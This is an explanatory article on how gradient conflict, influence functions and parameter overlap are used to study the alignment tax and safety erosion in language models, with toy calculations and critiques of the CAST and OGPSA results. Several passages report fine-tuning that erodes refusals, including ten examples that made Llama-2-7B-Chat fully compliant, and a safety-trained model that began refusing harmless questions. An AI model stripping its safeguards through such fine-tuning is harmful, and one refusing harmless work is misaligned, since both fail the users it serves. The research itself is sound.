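# Gradient conflict, influence functions and parameter overlap as tests of what safety training changes in a language model

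## What gradient conflict, influence and parameter overlap measure

Gradient conflict, influence functions and parameter overlap are measurements that researchers use to study what safety training does to a language model. A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training adjusts them a little at a time to reduce a loss, a number that is higher the worse the model does on a set of examples. Safety training has its own loss, which might be high when the model gives little probability to refusing a request for bomb-making instructions. But safety training changes weights that the model also needs for algebra and French, and researchers use the three measurements to find out where that sharing does harm.

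### Safety training, the alignment tax and safety erosion

Developers first pre-train a model on a huge body of text, which gives it general abilities, and then post-train it to shape how it responds to people. Safety training is part of post-training. It usually means supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce example answers such as refusals, or preference training, in which it learns to favour the answers that human or automated judges liked better. Here, the *safety objective* is the loss or reward this training uses. The *utility objective* is the loss on ordinary tasks such as mathematics or general knowledge, used as a proxy for capability.

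Safety training often reduces a model's general ability, a loss researchers call the *alignment tax* or safety tax. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the model's score on a set of general tests before safety training minus its score afterwards. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same definition for reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before they answer, but counts an improvement as a tax of zero. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) lists translation, reading comprehension and general question answering among the abilities that models lost after training on human preferences.

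The size of the tax depends heavily on the test. Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, on 10,000 safety examples. Its average safety score rose from 57 to 89. Its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 91% to 24%, but its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell only from 68.6% to 67.8%. MMLU alone would have shown almost no tax. Every measurement below that involves a "utility gradient" may also depend on which tasks the researchers chose.

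A tax also doesn't prove that the safety and utility objectives conflicted. Sun, Zhang and colleagues list other possible causes: the choice of training data, a badly specified objective, poorly calibrated refusals, optimiser settings and the sensitivity of the benchmarks. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives some direct evidence that data matters. Rewriting safety examples to resemble the target model's own output improved average reasoning accuracy over ordinary fine-tuning by 30.2% with one safety dataset and 21.2% with another. Reasoning also degraded more the further the safety data was from the model's own output. So part of the tax may come from the style of the examples rather than the aim of refusing harmful requests.

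*Safety erosion* occurs when further training on something else makes an aligned model less safe. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) reported that even common, harmless datasets can have this effect, though a weaker one than harmful data. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models that complied with almost no harmful requests on 100 benign examples. In the worst case, compliance rose to 85.7%, while accuracy on a set of science questions fell by only about 10%.

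In the *Safety Tax* (2025) experiments, training a model to reason made it less safe, and later safety training restored its safety but reduced its reasoning accuracy. Of two safety datasets, the one made of direct refusals restored more safety but reduced accuracy more.

### Where the update lands, what behaviour changes, and what causes it

Comparing a model's scores before and after safety training does not show which weights the training changed, what the model now does differently, or which part of the model is responsible for the new behaviour. Answering one of these questions does not necessarily answer the others.

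Guo and colleagues first measured how benign fine-tuning had changed the model's sensitivity to its weights, and found that, for safety, the change was largest in the last layers. They noted that this measurement shows where in the weights the change is, but not how the model arrives at its response to a harmful request, so they ran separate experiments on the model's internal activity to investigate that.

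Behaviour can also mislead. *DataShield* (2026) scored a model's internal activity on harmful prompts along two directions, one that tracks how harmful the prompt appears to the model and one that tracks its readiness to comply. Both scores rose after benign fine-tuning, and harmful and harmless prompts remained clearly separable. The model had become more compliant but could still tell the two kinds of prompt apart, although someone who saw only its outputs might well have guessed that it couldn't.

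Gradient conflict and parameter overlap help show where an update moves a model in parameter space. Influence functions link particular training examples to particular behaviours. None of the three can establish that a component causes a behaviour, because that requires intervening on the component and observing the result.

### Gradient conflict

The gradient of a loss is the list of its derivatives, one for each parameter. Each entry gives the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases. Write gₛ for the gradient of the safety loss and gᵤ for the gradient of the utility loss Lᵤ, both at the current weights θ. A step of plain gradient descent on the safety loss moves the weights from θ to θ − ηgₛ, where η is a small positive number, the learning rate. A first-order Taylor expansion then gives the effect on the utility loss:

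Lᵤ(θ − ηgₛ) ≈ Lᵤ(θ) − η(gₛ · gᵤ)

The dot product gₛ · gᵤ multiplies the two gradients entry by entry and adds up the results. The safety step also lowers the utility loss if the dot product is positive, but raises it if the dot product is negative, which is called *gradient conflict*. Sun, Liu and colleagues use this kind of dot product to derive the safety tax of a single training step. They compare a joint update on safety and reasoning with an update on reasoning alone. The difference in reasoning performance is −η(gₛ · gᵣ) plus terms of order η², where gᵣ is the reasoning gradient.

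Since gₛ · gᵤ = gᵤ · gₛ, the dot product also gives the first-order effect of a utility step on the safety loss. At any one set of weights, it therefore gives the same estimate for the alignment tax and for safety erosion. In practice, researchers measure the tax on a model that has not yet had safety training and erosion on one that has, and the two models' gradients can be very different.

To compare directions without regard to size, researchers divide by the lengths of the two vectors:

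cos(gₛ, gᵤ) = (gₛ · gᵤ) / (‖gₛ‖ ‖gᵤ‖)

The cosine similarity between two gradients ranges from −1, when they point in opposite directions, to 1, when they point in the same direction, and is 0 when they are at right angles.

The idea of gradient conflict comes from multi-task learning, the training of one network on several tasks at once. *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) defined two gradients as conflicting when their cosine is negative. It also proposed a remedy called PCGrad, which removes from each task's gradient the part that opposes the other's. Others had already used the cosine to judge whether an auxiliary task would be useful or whether two tasks were related. *SafeGrad* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) is one of the papers that applied the definition to safety, with a user's fine-tuning task and the safety objective as the two tasks.

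A toy model with four parameters shows how the measurement behaves. The parameters sit in two modules of two each, and the gradients are:

| | Safety gradient | Utility gradient | Dot product | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Module 1 | (3, −1) | (1, 1) | 2 | 0.45 |
| Module 2 | (0, 2) | (0.5, −2) | −4 | −0.97 |
| Whole model | (3, −1, 0, 2) | (1, 1, 0.5, −2) | −2 | −0.21 |

With η = 0.01, one safety step lowers the safety loss by about 0.14 and raises the utility loss by about 0.02. The safety and utility gradients agree moderately in the first module and oppose each other almost completely in the second. The overall cosine of −0.21 doesn't show this difference and could be misread as mild disagreement throughout the model. This is why Cai and colleagues map conflict separately for each attention head, one of the parallel units that move information between positions in the text.

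Unlike their cosines, the modules' dot products add up to the total (2 − 4 = −2). A module can have a cosine of −0.97 and still contribute almost nothing to the change in loss if its gradients are tiny. The dot product is therefore the relevant measure of how much damage a step does, and a map of cosines can draw attention to the wrong modules.

Yu and colleagues expected conflict to cause trouble when it coincides with a large difference in the sizes of the gradients and with high curvature, meaning that the gradients change quickly as the weights move. They did not think conflict was harmful by itself, since averaging the gradients is the right way to train on the sum of two losses even when the gradients disagree. They also proved sufficient conditions under which one PCGrad step gives a total loss at least as low as an ordinary step. One of those conditions requires the gradients to be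 more strongly opposed the closer they are in length. The toy gradients are close in length (3.7 and 2.5), so their cosine would have to be below about −0.92 to meet this condition. Their cosine is −0.21, so the theorem does not apply to them.

That reassurance about averaging holds only for joint training. Training on safety data alone never adds the utility gradient to the update, so no term in the update works to reduce the utility loss after a step raises it. Sun, Zhang and colleagues therefore treat safety training as a problem of continual learning, in which a network learns tasks in sequence and tends to forget earlier ones. To avoid harming the abilities to be kept, they require the update to have a dot product of zero with the gradients of those abilities. They acknowledge that this is a first-order condition.

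In the toy model, adding 0.32 times the utility gradient to the safety gradient gives (3.32, −0.68, 0.16, 1.36), whose dot product with the utility gradient is zero. A step using this combined gradient leaves the utility loss unchanged to first order and keeps about 95% of the original progress on safety. Removing the conflict loses little safety progress when the cosine between the two gradients is small in magnitude, as it is here.

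### What the first-order picture leaves out

For a step −ηgₛ, the expansion above drops the term ½η²gₛᵀHᵤgₛ. Here Hᵤ is the *Hessian* of the utility loss, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how the loss curves. Suppose the utility loss in the toy model has a curvature of 1 along each of the first three parameters and 10 along the last, with no interaction between them. The dropped term is then 25η². At η = 0.01 it adds 0.0025 to a first-order rise of 0.02, which hardly matters. At η = 0.1 it adds 0.25 to a first-order rise of 0.2, so it is larger than the first-order term.

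The optimiser is another complication, because few people train language models with plain gradient descent. Adam, a very common choice, divides each parameter's step by a running estimate of how large that parameter's gradients have recently been, so parameters with small gradients move further than they otherwise would. Adam's first step depends almost entirely on the signs of the gradient, and in the toy model it is close to −η(1, −1, 0, 1). The utility loss again rises by about 0.02 at η = 0.01, but this is a coincidence of the numbers chosen. The first module's contribution changes from 2 to 0, and the second's from −4 to −2, so a map of raw gradients would show a benefit from the first module that the Adam update does not produce.

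Published measurements often don't account for the difference between gradients and the updates the optimizer applies. Yi and colleagues define conflict on the raw gradients but train with AdamW, a variant of Adam. They found a cosine of 0.02 between the gradients of the user's task and the safety objective when the user's data were harmless, −0.05 when a quarter of the data were harmful, and −0.16 when all of them were. This steady decline is plausible, but the updates AdamW applied may have been rather better or worse aligned than the gradients.

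### Influence functions

An *influence function* estimates how a model would change if one training example counted slightly more or less. The alternative is to add or remove the example, retrain the model and compare, which takes far too much computation to do for every example in a large dataset. Statisticians developed the method in the 1970s, and Grosse, Bae and colleagues scaled it to language models with up to 52 billion parameters in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023).

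The derivation is short. Suppose that the weights θ* minimise the average training loss, so that its gradient there is zero. Now give an example z a small additional weight ε. At the new minimum, the gradient of the old training loss plus ε times the gradient of the loss on z must again be zero. Differentiating that condition with respect to ε, at ε = 0, gives the rate at which the best weights shift:

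dθ*/dε = −H⁻¹∇L(z)

Here H is the Hessian of the training loss and ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on the example z. The dot product of this shift with the gradient of another quantity, such as the loss on a test question, gives the effect on that quantity. In a dataset of N examples, adding a copy of z corresponds to ε = 1/N, and removing z corresponds to ε = −1/N.

Now let z be a safety example with gradient gₛ, and let the quantity of interest be the utility loss. The influence of the example on the utility loss is:

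−gᵤᵀH⁻¹gₛ

If H is the identity matrix (a curvature of 1 in every direction), this reduces to −gᵤ · gₛ. Apart from the step size, that is the change in utility loss from the section on gradient conflict. So a plain dot product of gradients is an influence function with the curvature left out. Grosse and colleagues tested it as a simple baseline, and it agreed less well with their reference calculation than the methods that account for curvature.

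Omitting the inverse Hessian can change the sign of the estimate as well as its accuracy. If the *training* loss in the toy model has a curvature of 10 along the last parameter and 1 along the others, the inverse Hessian divides the last parameter's contribution by 10. That contribution goes from −4 to −0.4, and the total goes from −2 to +1.6. The plain dot product therefore implies that the safety example damages utility, while the influence function implies that it improves utility.

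High curvature made the damage worse in the previous calculation but reduces an example's influence here, because the two calculations measure different things. A gradient step moves the weights in the direction set by the gradient, and if the utility loss curves steeply in that direction, the step raises the loss more than expected. An influence function estimates where the weights would settle if training ran to completion with the example counting for more. If the rest of the training data hold a parameter tightly in place, one additional example can barely shift it, however large its gradient. Which calculation is the better guide depends on the training. A hundred steps of safety fine-tuning alone more closely resemble the gradient step, while a long run on a mixture of data more closely resembles the case described by the influence function.

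The sign convention for influence differs between papers. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) measures influence on a test loss, so a positive value means that the example raises the loss. Under that convention, the toy example's influence is +2 with the identity and −1.6 with the curvature. Grosse and colleagues measure influence on the log-probability of an answer, so a positive value means that the example makes the answer more likely.

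Real networks break the assumptions in the derivation of influence functions. Developers usually stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, there may be many equally good minima, and the Hessian may have no inverse or may have negative curvature in some directions. Researchers therefore replace the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton Hessian, which never has negative curvature, and add a constant λ to the curvature in every direction, which is called damping. Even then, a language model's matrix is far too large to invert directly, so they use approximations such as EK-FAC, which works layer by layer.

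The choice of damping, λ, can change the sign of an influence estimate. In the toy model the damped total is 2/(1 + λ) − 4/(10 + λ), which is positive when λ is below 8 and negative when it is above 8. Two researchers with the same model and data could therefore disagree about whether an example was harmful because they chose different values of λ. As λ grows, differences in curvature matter less, and the influence function approaches a scaled-down dot product. Grosse and colleagues set λ to a tenth of the average curvature in each layer, which in the toy model would be well below 8.

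The substitutions also change what the influence estimate measures. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that influence functions in neural networks poorly match the results of actual retraining. Their version approximates how the model would respond to the example if it were kept close to its present weights and outputs. They expect it to miss large reorganisations of the network during training.

### Parameter overlap and the Fisher matrix

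*Parameter overlap* is the degree to which two objectives depend on, or change, the same parts of a model. Researchers use the term for two different things.

The simpler version of parameter overlap scores every weight for its importance to safety and to utility, then counts how many weights rank highly on both lists. A common way to check importance is to delete the high-ranking weights and see how the model's behavior changes. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that deleting the 3% of a model's weights chosen for their relevance to safety made safety collapse, while deleting a similar share elsewhere left its capabilities intact.

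The other version measures overlap between directions, which are combinations of weights that change together. Two updates can involve all the same weights and still share no direction. For example, the updates (1, 1) and (1, −1) each change both of two weights by the same amount, but their dot product is zero. Measuring this overlap requires a set of directions that matter for an objective. Sun, Zhang and colleagues compute gradients on several small datasets, each covering one general ability such as reasoning, coding or truthfulness, and define the general-capability subspace as all combinations of those gradients. The overlap is the part of the safety gradient that lies inside this subspace.

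The two versions of overlap give different results for the toy model. Its last parameter has the largest entry in the utility gradient and the second largest in the safety gradient, so the objectives overlap considerably when measured by weights. They hardly overlap when measured by direction, because only 4.6% of the squared length of the safety gradient lies along the utility gradient. Neither figure has a sign, so neither shows whether the objectives agree or conflict. The first and last parameters both matter to both objectives, for example, but the objectives agree at the first and conflict at the last. Finding out whether they conflict overall requires the dot product of the two gradients.

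Many studies of overlap use the *Fisher information matrix*, which describes how strongly small changes in a model's weights affect its output probabilities. To estimate it, one samples an answer from the model for a given prompt, takes the gradient of the answer's log-probability, and multiplies that gradient by its own transpose to form a matrix. The Fisher matrix F is the average of these matrices over many prompts and answers. If the weights change by a small amount Δθ, the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the original and new output distributions, a standard measure of how much they differ, is about ½ΔθᵀFΔθ. The model's outputs are therefore most sensitive to weight changes in the directions where F is largest. Springer and colleagues take the few most sensitive directions for a safety behaviour and call their span the behaviour's alignment sensitivity subspace.

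Work on safety erosion uses this matrix because gradient conflict can miss the damage fine-tuning does. Springer and colleagues assume, as an idealisation, that the aligned model is already optimal for safety. Its safety gradient is then zero, and so is the dot product of that gradient with any other, whatever the fine-tuning data contains. A large enough move in a sensitive direction would still damage safety, in proportion to the square of the move's size. Real aligned models are not exactly at an optimum, but the closer they are to one, the less a dot product can reveal about erosion and the more erosion depends on curvature.

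Guo and colleagues use the *empirical* Fisher matrix, which is computed from fixed target answers (refusals, in the case of safety) instead of answers sampled from the model. It takes less computation and is widely used, but Grosse and colleagues warn that its properties are less favourable than those of the true matrix. For judging whether an overlap is large, the overlap between two ordinary tasks, such as French and algebra, would be a much fairer baseline than chance. Springer and colleagues show that a random direction in a space of n dimensions has only about d/n of its squared length in any fixed subspace of d dimensions. With ten directions and eight billion weights, that is about one part in a billion, so almost any overlap between real gradients will look enormous compared with chance.

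### What mechanistic interpretability does instead

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to reverse-engineer the computation inside a network. They mostly study the internal activity that a prompt produces, whereas the three measurements above start from gradients and weights. They may train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activity as a large set of features, each meant to stand for one concept. They may also use ablation, which means switching off a component to see which behaviour depends on it, or activation patching, which means copying activity from one run or model into another. Guo and colleagues used patching to compare an aligned model with its benign fine-tuned version. They gave both models the same harmful prompt, replaced the activity at one layer of one model with that of the other, and measured whether the balance shifted between refusing and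 complying. Such an experiment can show that a layer causes a refusal on the prompts tested, but not which training examples made the layer work that way.

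## The case that opposed gradients mark where capability is lost

Some researchers think the alignment tax comes mostly from a minority of a model's components, those that ordinary tasks depend on heavily and whose weights the safety and utility objectives push in opposite directions. If this is right, a developer could find these components before safety training, leave them unchanged, and get similar safety while losing much less capability. The most direct evidence comes from Cai and colleagues, who scored every attention head for conflict and then tested the scores by training different groups of heads.

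### How the conflict score works

Their method, Conflict-Aware Sparse Tuning (CAST), gives each head h a score with two parts. The first part is optimisation conflict:

O(h) = (1 − cos(gₛ(h), gᵤ(h))) / 2

Here gₛ(h) and gᵤ(h) are the safety and utility gradients for that head's weights. O is 0 when the two gradients point the same way, 0.5 when they are at right angles and 1 when they are exactly opposed. In the toy model of the previous section, O is 0.28 for the first module and 0.99 for the second.

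A cosine ignores the size of the gradients and the importance of the head, so the second part of the score measures sensitivity by ablation. Cai and colleagues switch off one head at a time and record how much the accuracy on general questions changes, and how much the refusal rate on harmful prompts changes. They convert each change into a percentile rank among all heads, from 0 to 1, and compute:

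S(h) = exp(utility rank − safety rank)

S ranges from 0.37 to 2.72. It is lowest for a head that matters greatly to refusals and hardly at all to general questions, and highest for a head that matters greatly to general questions and hardly at all to refusals. The conflict score is C = O · S.

For calibration, they used 500 MMLU questions and 500 plainly worded harmful requests from WildJailbreak, a dataset of harmful and harmless prompts. The calculation needs no training and, with 100 prompts, takes about a minute per head on one high-end GPU, or roughly 17 hours for the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B. They scored and trained only the query projections, the matrices that determine what each head looks for in the text, because these divide cleanly by head.

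The name "high-conflict" is a little misleading for heads with a high C, because the score combines gradient opposition with importance, and importance can easily outweigh opposition. A head whose gradients are at right angles, and so do not conflict, scores 0.5 × 2.72 = 1.36 if it has the top utility rank and the bottom safety rank. A head with exactly opposed gradients and equal ranks scores only 1.

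The ablation ranks may also be noisy. With 500 questions, each answer accounts for 0.2 percentage points of accuracy, and switching off one head in a thousand will often change only a few answers. The formula also uses the absolute size of the change, so a head whose removal improves accuracy ranks as high as one whose removal lowers it by the same amount.

### Training one quarter of the heads

To test the score, Cai and colleagues sorted the heads by C and divided them into four equal buckets. They trained either the top or the bottom bucket and froze the rest of the model. For comparison, they also trained a random quarter of the heads, and all the heads. Every run used the same training data and settings, so the runs that trained a quarter of the heads differed only in which heads they trained. All runs used LoRA, which trains small additions to the weights instead of the weights themselves.

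The training set had 10,000 examples from WildJailbreak, half harmful requests and half benign. The general score in the table below averages MMLU, GSM8K, MATH (a harder set of mathematics problems) and CSQA (a commonsense quiz). The safety score is the share of harmful prompts the model resisted, averaged over three collections. All figures are percentages, averaged over three runs.

| Heads trained | Llama general | Llama safety | Qwen general | Qwen safety | Mistral general | Mistral safety |
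|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 66.1 | 67.2 | 76.9 | 57.3 | 35.5 | 50.1 |
| All | 36.8 | 90.6 | 49.9 | 88.7 | 26.1 | 73.0 |
| Random quarter | 57.8 | 94.4 | 70.5 | 78.6 | 30.9 | 66.1 |
| High-conflict quarter | 56.0 | 91.8 | 54.8 | 77.3 | 19.3 | 70.2 |
| Low-conflict quarter | 61.3 | 92.6 | 73.3 | 81.5 | 32.5 | 65.1 |

The runs with the low-conflict heads kept the most general ability in all three models. Since the runs did not end up equally safe, a fairer measure is the number of general points lost per safety point gained. On Llama, this ratio was 0.19 with the low-conflict heads, 0.30 with random heads, 0.41 with the high-conflict heads and 1.25 with all heads. In the same order, the ratios were 0.15, 0.30, 1.10 and 0.86 for Qwen, and 0.19, 0.29, 0.81 and 0.41 for Mistral.

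The Qwen and Mistral results are the best evidence for the localised view. Both models lost more general points per safety point gained from training only the high-conflict quarter of the model than from training all of it. Mistral also lost more general points in total, 16.2 against 9.4. This is hard to explain if the damage depends only on how much of the model one trains.

But most of the improvement over full training came from training fewer heads rather than from choosing those with low conflict. On Llama, full training lost 29.3 points of general capability. Training a random quarter of the heads avoided 21.0 points of that loss, and training the low-conflict quarter avoided another 3.5. On Qwen, full training lost 27.0 points, of which a random quarter avoided 20.6 and the low-conflict quarter another 2.8. Training Llama's high-conflict heads was also only slightly worse than training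 random ones, and it gave a better score on MATH (42.9% against 39.7%).

Cai and colleagues report that training only the low-conflict heads makes a model at least as safe as full training does. That is true of Llama, but Qwen ended up 7 points less safe and Mistral 8 points. In Mistral, training the low-conflict quarter of heads improved safety less than any of the other choices did.

They explain the results by what they call modular heterogeneity. Attention heads specialise, some in refusing and others in reasoning, so the same update can be harmless in one head and very damaging in another. They found the high-conflict heads concentrated in the middle-to-deep layers, which fits the explanation but complicates the test, because the buckets differ in depth as well as conflict. A random quarter spread over the whole model does not control for depth, so a better control would be a random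 set of heads with the same spread across layers as the high-conflict set.

In a second experiment, Cai and colleagues repeated the training with PCGrad, which removes the opposing part of the gradient. They computed the utility gradient from their MMLU calibration questions. When they trained all of Llama's heads, PCGrad raised the general average from 36.8 to 59.7 and hardly changed safety (90.6 to 89.8). If removing the opposing part of the gradient prevents most of the damage, that part probably caused much of it.

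The results for the other two models make this less clear. PCGrad raised Qwen's general average from 49.9 to 74.1 but lowered its safety score from 88.7 to 77.0, and it lowered Mistral's safety score from 73.0 to 58.9. Some of the capability gain in these models may have come from the safety training having less effect. Mistral's MMLU score also rose above its starting level, from 47.0% to 53.1%, which would not be expected from projection alone. PCGrad, as Yu and colleagues defined it, also trains on the second task, so the models may have learned something from the MMLU questions.

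Applying PCGrad to only the quarter of heads with the least conflict worked well on Llama, scoring 64.8 for general ability, close to the original model's 66.1. On Qwen, it was safer than applying PCGrad to all heads but no better for general ability (74.2 against 74.1). On Mistral, it scored lower for general ability (36.5 against 38.6), which contradicts the paper's claim that this method achieved the highest utility across all models.

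### How well the score predicts the cost

Cai and colleagues also trained on each of the four buckets separately and correlated the bucket's average conflict score with the general ability lost per point of safety gained. When they measured the loss on MMLU alone, the correlation was between 0.94 and 1.00. Across all the general tests, they report a correlation of at least 0.80, although their introduction gives a range of 0.73 to 0.95.

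Gradient conflict by itself did much worse. On Llama, O alone had a correlation of −0.13 with the drop in MMLU score, so training the buckets with more strongly opposed gradients lowered the score slightly less, if anything. The authors report that sensitivity alone was also inadequate and conclude that the combination is essential. Taken at face value, these results contradict the simple claim that opposed gradients mark where capability is lost. They support the narrower claim that opposed gradients do so in heads on which general ability already depends.

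However, four buckets give only four data points, which is very few for a correlation. The University of Connecticut's *r Critical Value Table* puts the threshold for significance at the 5% level at 0.950 for a sample of this size. If two normally distributed quantities are unrelated, four points are equally likely to give any correlation from −1 to 1, so the two-sided p-value is 1 − |r|. A correlation of 0.80 therefore has a p-value of 0.20.

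The negative result for O is just as weak. By the usual approximation, the 95% confidence interval around −0.13 runs from about −0.97 to 0.95, so the true correlation could be almost anything. The experiment cannot show that gradient conflict is useless on its own or that the combined score is much better.

Agreement between the models strengthens the case. If the score had no predictive value, each model would have a 10% chance of producing a correlation of 0.80 or more, and three independent models would have a one-in-a-thousand chance of all doing so. The tests share their data and procedure, so they are not fully independent, but coincidence is still not a very good explanation. Studies of multi-task learning in other fields have used much larger samples to test whether conflict predicts harm.

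The buckets, at about 256 heads each on Llama, are also too coarse to support the claim that a small group of heads causes most of the loss in general ability. Cai and colleagues also trained the lowest-scoring 50% and 75% of heads instead of the lowest 25%, and general ability fell further while safety barely changed. None of those heads are in the high-conflict bucket, so training other heads must cause part of the loss. Training only the highest-scoring 1% or 5% of heads would test the claim more directly.

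The diagnosis also depends on the subject of the calibration questions, though it changed little when Cai and colleagues used 100 samples instead of 500. When they calibrated on GSM8K instead of MMLU, a different bucket became the best one to train. They acknowledge that each kind of task may have its own conflict pattern, and that their calibration sets may not represent coding or creative writing. So which heads are safe to train may depend on which abilities the calibration set covers.

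They state two other limits. The map is fixed before training, but the conflict may move as the weights change. The January 2026 preprint also listed the restriction to query projections as a limitation, because the model's feed-forward layers contain most of its parameters and are important for storing facts. The conference version leaves this out, but the restriction still applies. The experiment doesn't show whether conflict is equally concentrated in the rest of the network.

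### Lost ability or a changed way of answering

Much of the measured loss is in mathematics, and some of it may not be a loss of mathematical ability. In one example from Cai and colleagues, the fully trained model was asked for the total number of frogs in two lakes. It answered 66, without any working, when the correct total was 81. It answered a question about an internet bill correctly, with 80, but again showed no working. The prompt had asked for a step-by-step solution, so Cai and colleagues count this as a failure to follow instructions. They call the general pattern "reasoning collapse", and they also found that the model had begun to refuse some harmless questions.

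A model that has stopped writing out its steps will do badly on multi-step problems even if it still knows how to solve them. That would explain why full training ruined Qwen's GSM8K score but barely changed its score on MMLU, where the answer is a single letter. When only a random quarter of Qwen's heads were trained, the model scored 71.4% on GSM8K after ordinary training and 36.2% after training with PCGrad. PCGrad removes gradient conflict, which should not halve a mathematics score, but a small shift in how the model answers could.

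In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained a model from scratch on the biographies of 100,000 invented people and taught it to answer questions about them. They then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. The gradients of the old and new tasks pointed in opposite directions at this stage, so measuring gradient conflict would have correctly predicted the drop in accuracy.

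The model still had the facts, though. Zheng and colleagues retrained it briefly on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half, which covered facts that the retraining had not repeated. Accuracy returned to nearly 100% when they retrained the model from step 150, and to 96% when they retrained it from the end of training. The earlier drop in accuracy therefore came mostly from the model not using the facts to answer that kind of question.

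They found the same thing with safety. Ten examples designed to make Llama-2-7B-Chat totally obedient reduced its safety score from 100% to 0%, and ten refusal examples brought it back to about 99%.

In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained a model on new facts and tracked its recall of old ones. Recall collapsed when the training began, partly recovered as it continued, without any retraining on the old facts, and then slowly declined. They argue that learning the new facts first shifts the internal representations of all the old ones in a common direction, which hides the old facts but leaves them distinguishable from one another. They attribute the later decline to changes specific to each fact, and argue that only these do permanent damage. They conclude that accuracy at a single point in training cannot show whether knowledge has been erased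 or only hidden.

Neither study tested how safety training affects mathematics, so it is unclear how much of the loss on GSM8K was recoverable. Briefly retraining the damaged model on a few worked solutions and testing it on unrelated problems would help show this. Even a worked example in the prompt might help, and Cai and colleagues used none in their tests. If the ability is hidden rather than erased, users still get wrong answers, but a short repair after safety training might do developers as much good as freezing the right heads.

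The studies also disagree about where to intervene. In the biography experiments, Zheng and colleagues raised old-task accuracy from 11% to 44% by freezing the bottom layers. Other methods, including gradient-based ones, reached at most 22%. They trace the problem to the bottom layers and the input embeddings, the vectors that represent each word or word fragment. Cai and colleagues found conflict in the middle-to-deep layers, but their map does not include embeddings.

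### Removing the capability component from each update

A developer who accepts that conflict causes the damage can reduce the conflict without locating it in particular heads. Sun and colleagues view safety training as continual learning, and they built Orthogonal Gradient Projection for Safety Alignment (OGPSA) on that view. The method trains the whole model but removes from each safety gradient the part that lies in an estimated capability subspace.

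The estimate comes from two small reference sets: 200 examples from UltraFeedback, which represent helpfulness, and 200 from HaluEval, which represent truthfulness. Every few steps, the method computes the gradient of the loss on a batch from each set. It then converts the two gradients into perpendicular vectors of length 1, u₁ and u₂, by a standard procedure called Gram-Schmidt. Each safety gradient loses its component along both:

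g̃ₛ = gₛ − (gₛ · u₁)u₁ − (gₛ · u₂)u₂

The optimizer then updates the model with g̃ₛ as usual. With a single reference gradient, this is the same operation that added 0.32 times the utility gradient in the toy model.

Sun and colleagues prove that, among directions that leave the reference losses unchanged to first order, −g̃ₛ lowers the safety loss fastest. In the proof, any such direction v is perpendicular to u₁ and u₂, so gₛ · v equals g̃ₛ · v. Among vectors of length 1, this product is most negative when v points directly away from g̃ₛ.

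PCGrad removes a component only when it would do harm, whereas OGPSA removes it whether it would raise or lower the reference loss. But removing a helpful component would reduce capability further, at least to first order, so if OGPSA preserves capability, the harmful components probably outweighed the helpful ones. This is indirect evidence of conflict, and Sun and colleagues leave direct measurements to future work.

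They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 safety examples in which the desired answer was a refusal. The table gives some results for supervised fine-tuning followed by direct preference optimisation (DPO).

| Test | Qwen original | Qwen standard | Qwen OGPSA | Llama original | Llama standard | Llama OGPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongReject (resisting jailbreaks) | 44.8 | 95.5 | 97.1 | 56.6 | 99.9 | 94.5 |
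| WildChat (refusing toxic requests) | 16.0 | 65.8 | 63.6 | 15.8 | 59.4 | 45.8 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 64.3 | 51.9 | 64.0 | 67.3 | 43.3 | 57.7 |
| AdvGLUE (robustness to altered text) | 77.6 | 66.9 | 72.4 | 46.3 | 34.5 | 43.7 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 3.3 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 1.9 | 0.3 | 3.3 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 73.5 | 72.1 | 70.6 | 71.1 | 69.0 | 70.0 |

OGPSA most clearly helped with instruction following, where it prevented nearly all of the loss on Qwen and 60% of it on Llama. It reduced safety very little on Qwen, but on Llama it lowered safety by 5 points on jailbreaks and 14 on toxic requests. Qwen's MMLU score also ended up lower than with standard training.

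The paper's headline result is an "average gain" that rises from 34.0% to 42.7% on Qwen and from 19.7% to 33.0% on Llama. This is the mean percentage change from the original model over ten tests, and it gives SimpleQA far too much weight because the original scores on that test are so low. On Qwen, the difference between 0.5% and 3.0% on SimpleQA accounts for 7.5 of the 8.8 points of improvement. On Llama, SimpleQA accounts for more than the entire improvement, and without it standard training would have the higher average gain, 31.4% against 28.6%. Sun and colleagues advise readers to look at the individual tests, and the results for instruction following are much more persuasive than the average.

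Mixing ordinary data into safety training is the obvious alternative to OGPSA. When Sun and colleagues added 10,000 UltraFeedback examples to supervised fine-tuning on Qwen, resistance to jailbreaks fell from 90.5% to 70.4%, and instruction following fell from 57.3% to 53.4%. OGPSA scored 87.4% on jailbreak resistance and 63.0% on instruction following. It took 2 hours 56 minutes, compared with 4 hours 5 minutes for the mixed data and 1 hour 49 minutes for plain fine-tuning.

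The choice of reference data had some odd effects. In supervised fine-tuning on Qwen, protecting only the UltraFeedback gradient left SimpleQA at 1.2%, while protecting only the HaluEval gradient restored it to 3.7%. When Sun and colleagues used only GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, SimpleQA recovered to 3.4% and instruction following rose from 57.3% to 60.6%, so the HaluEval result may not come from protecting truthfulness specifically.

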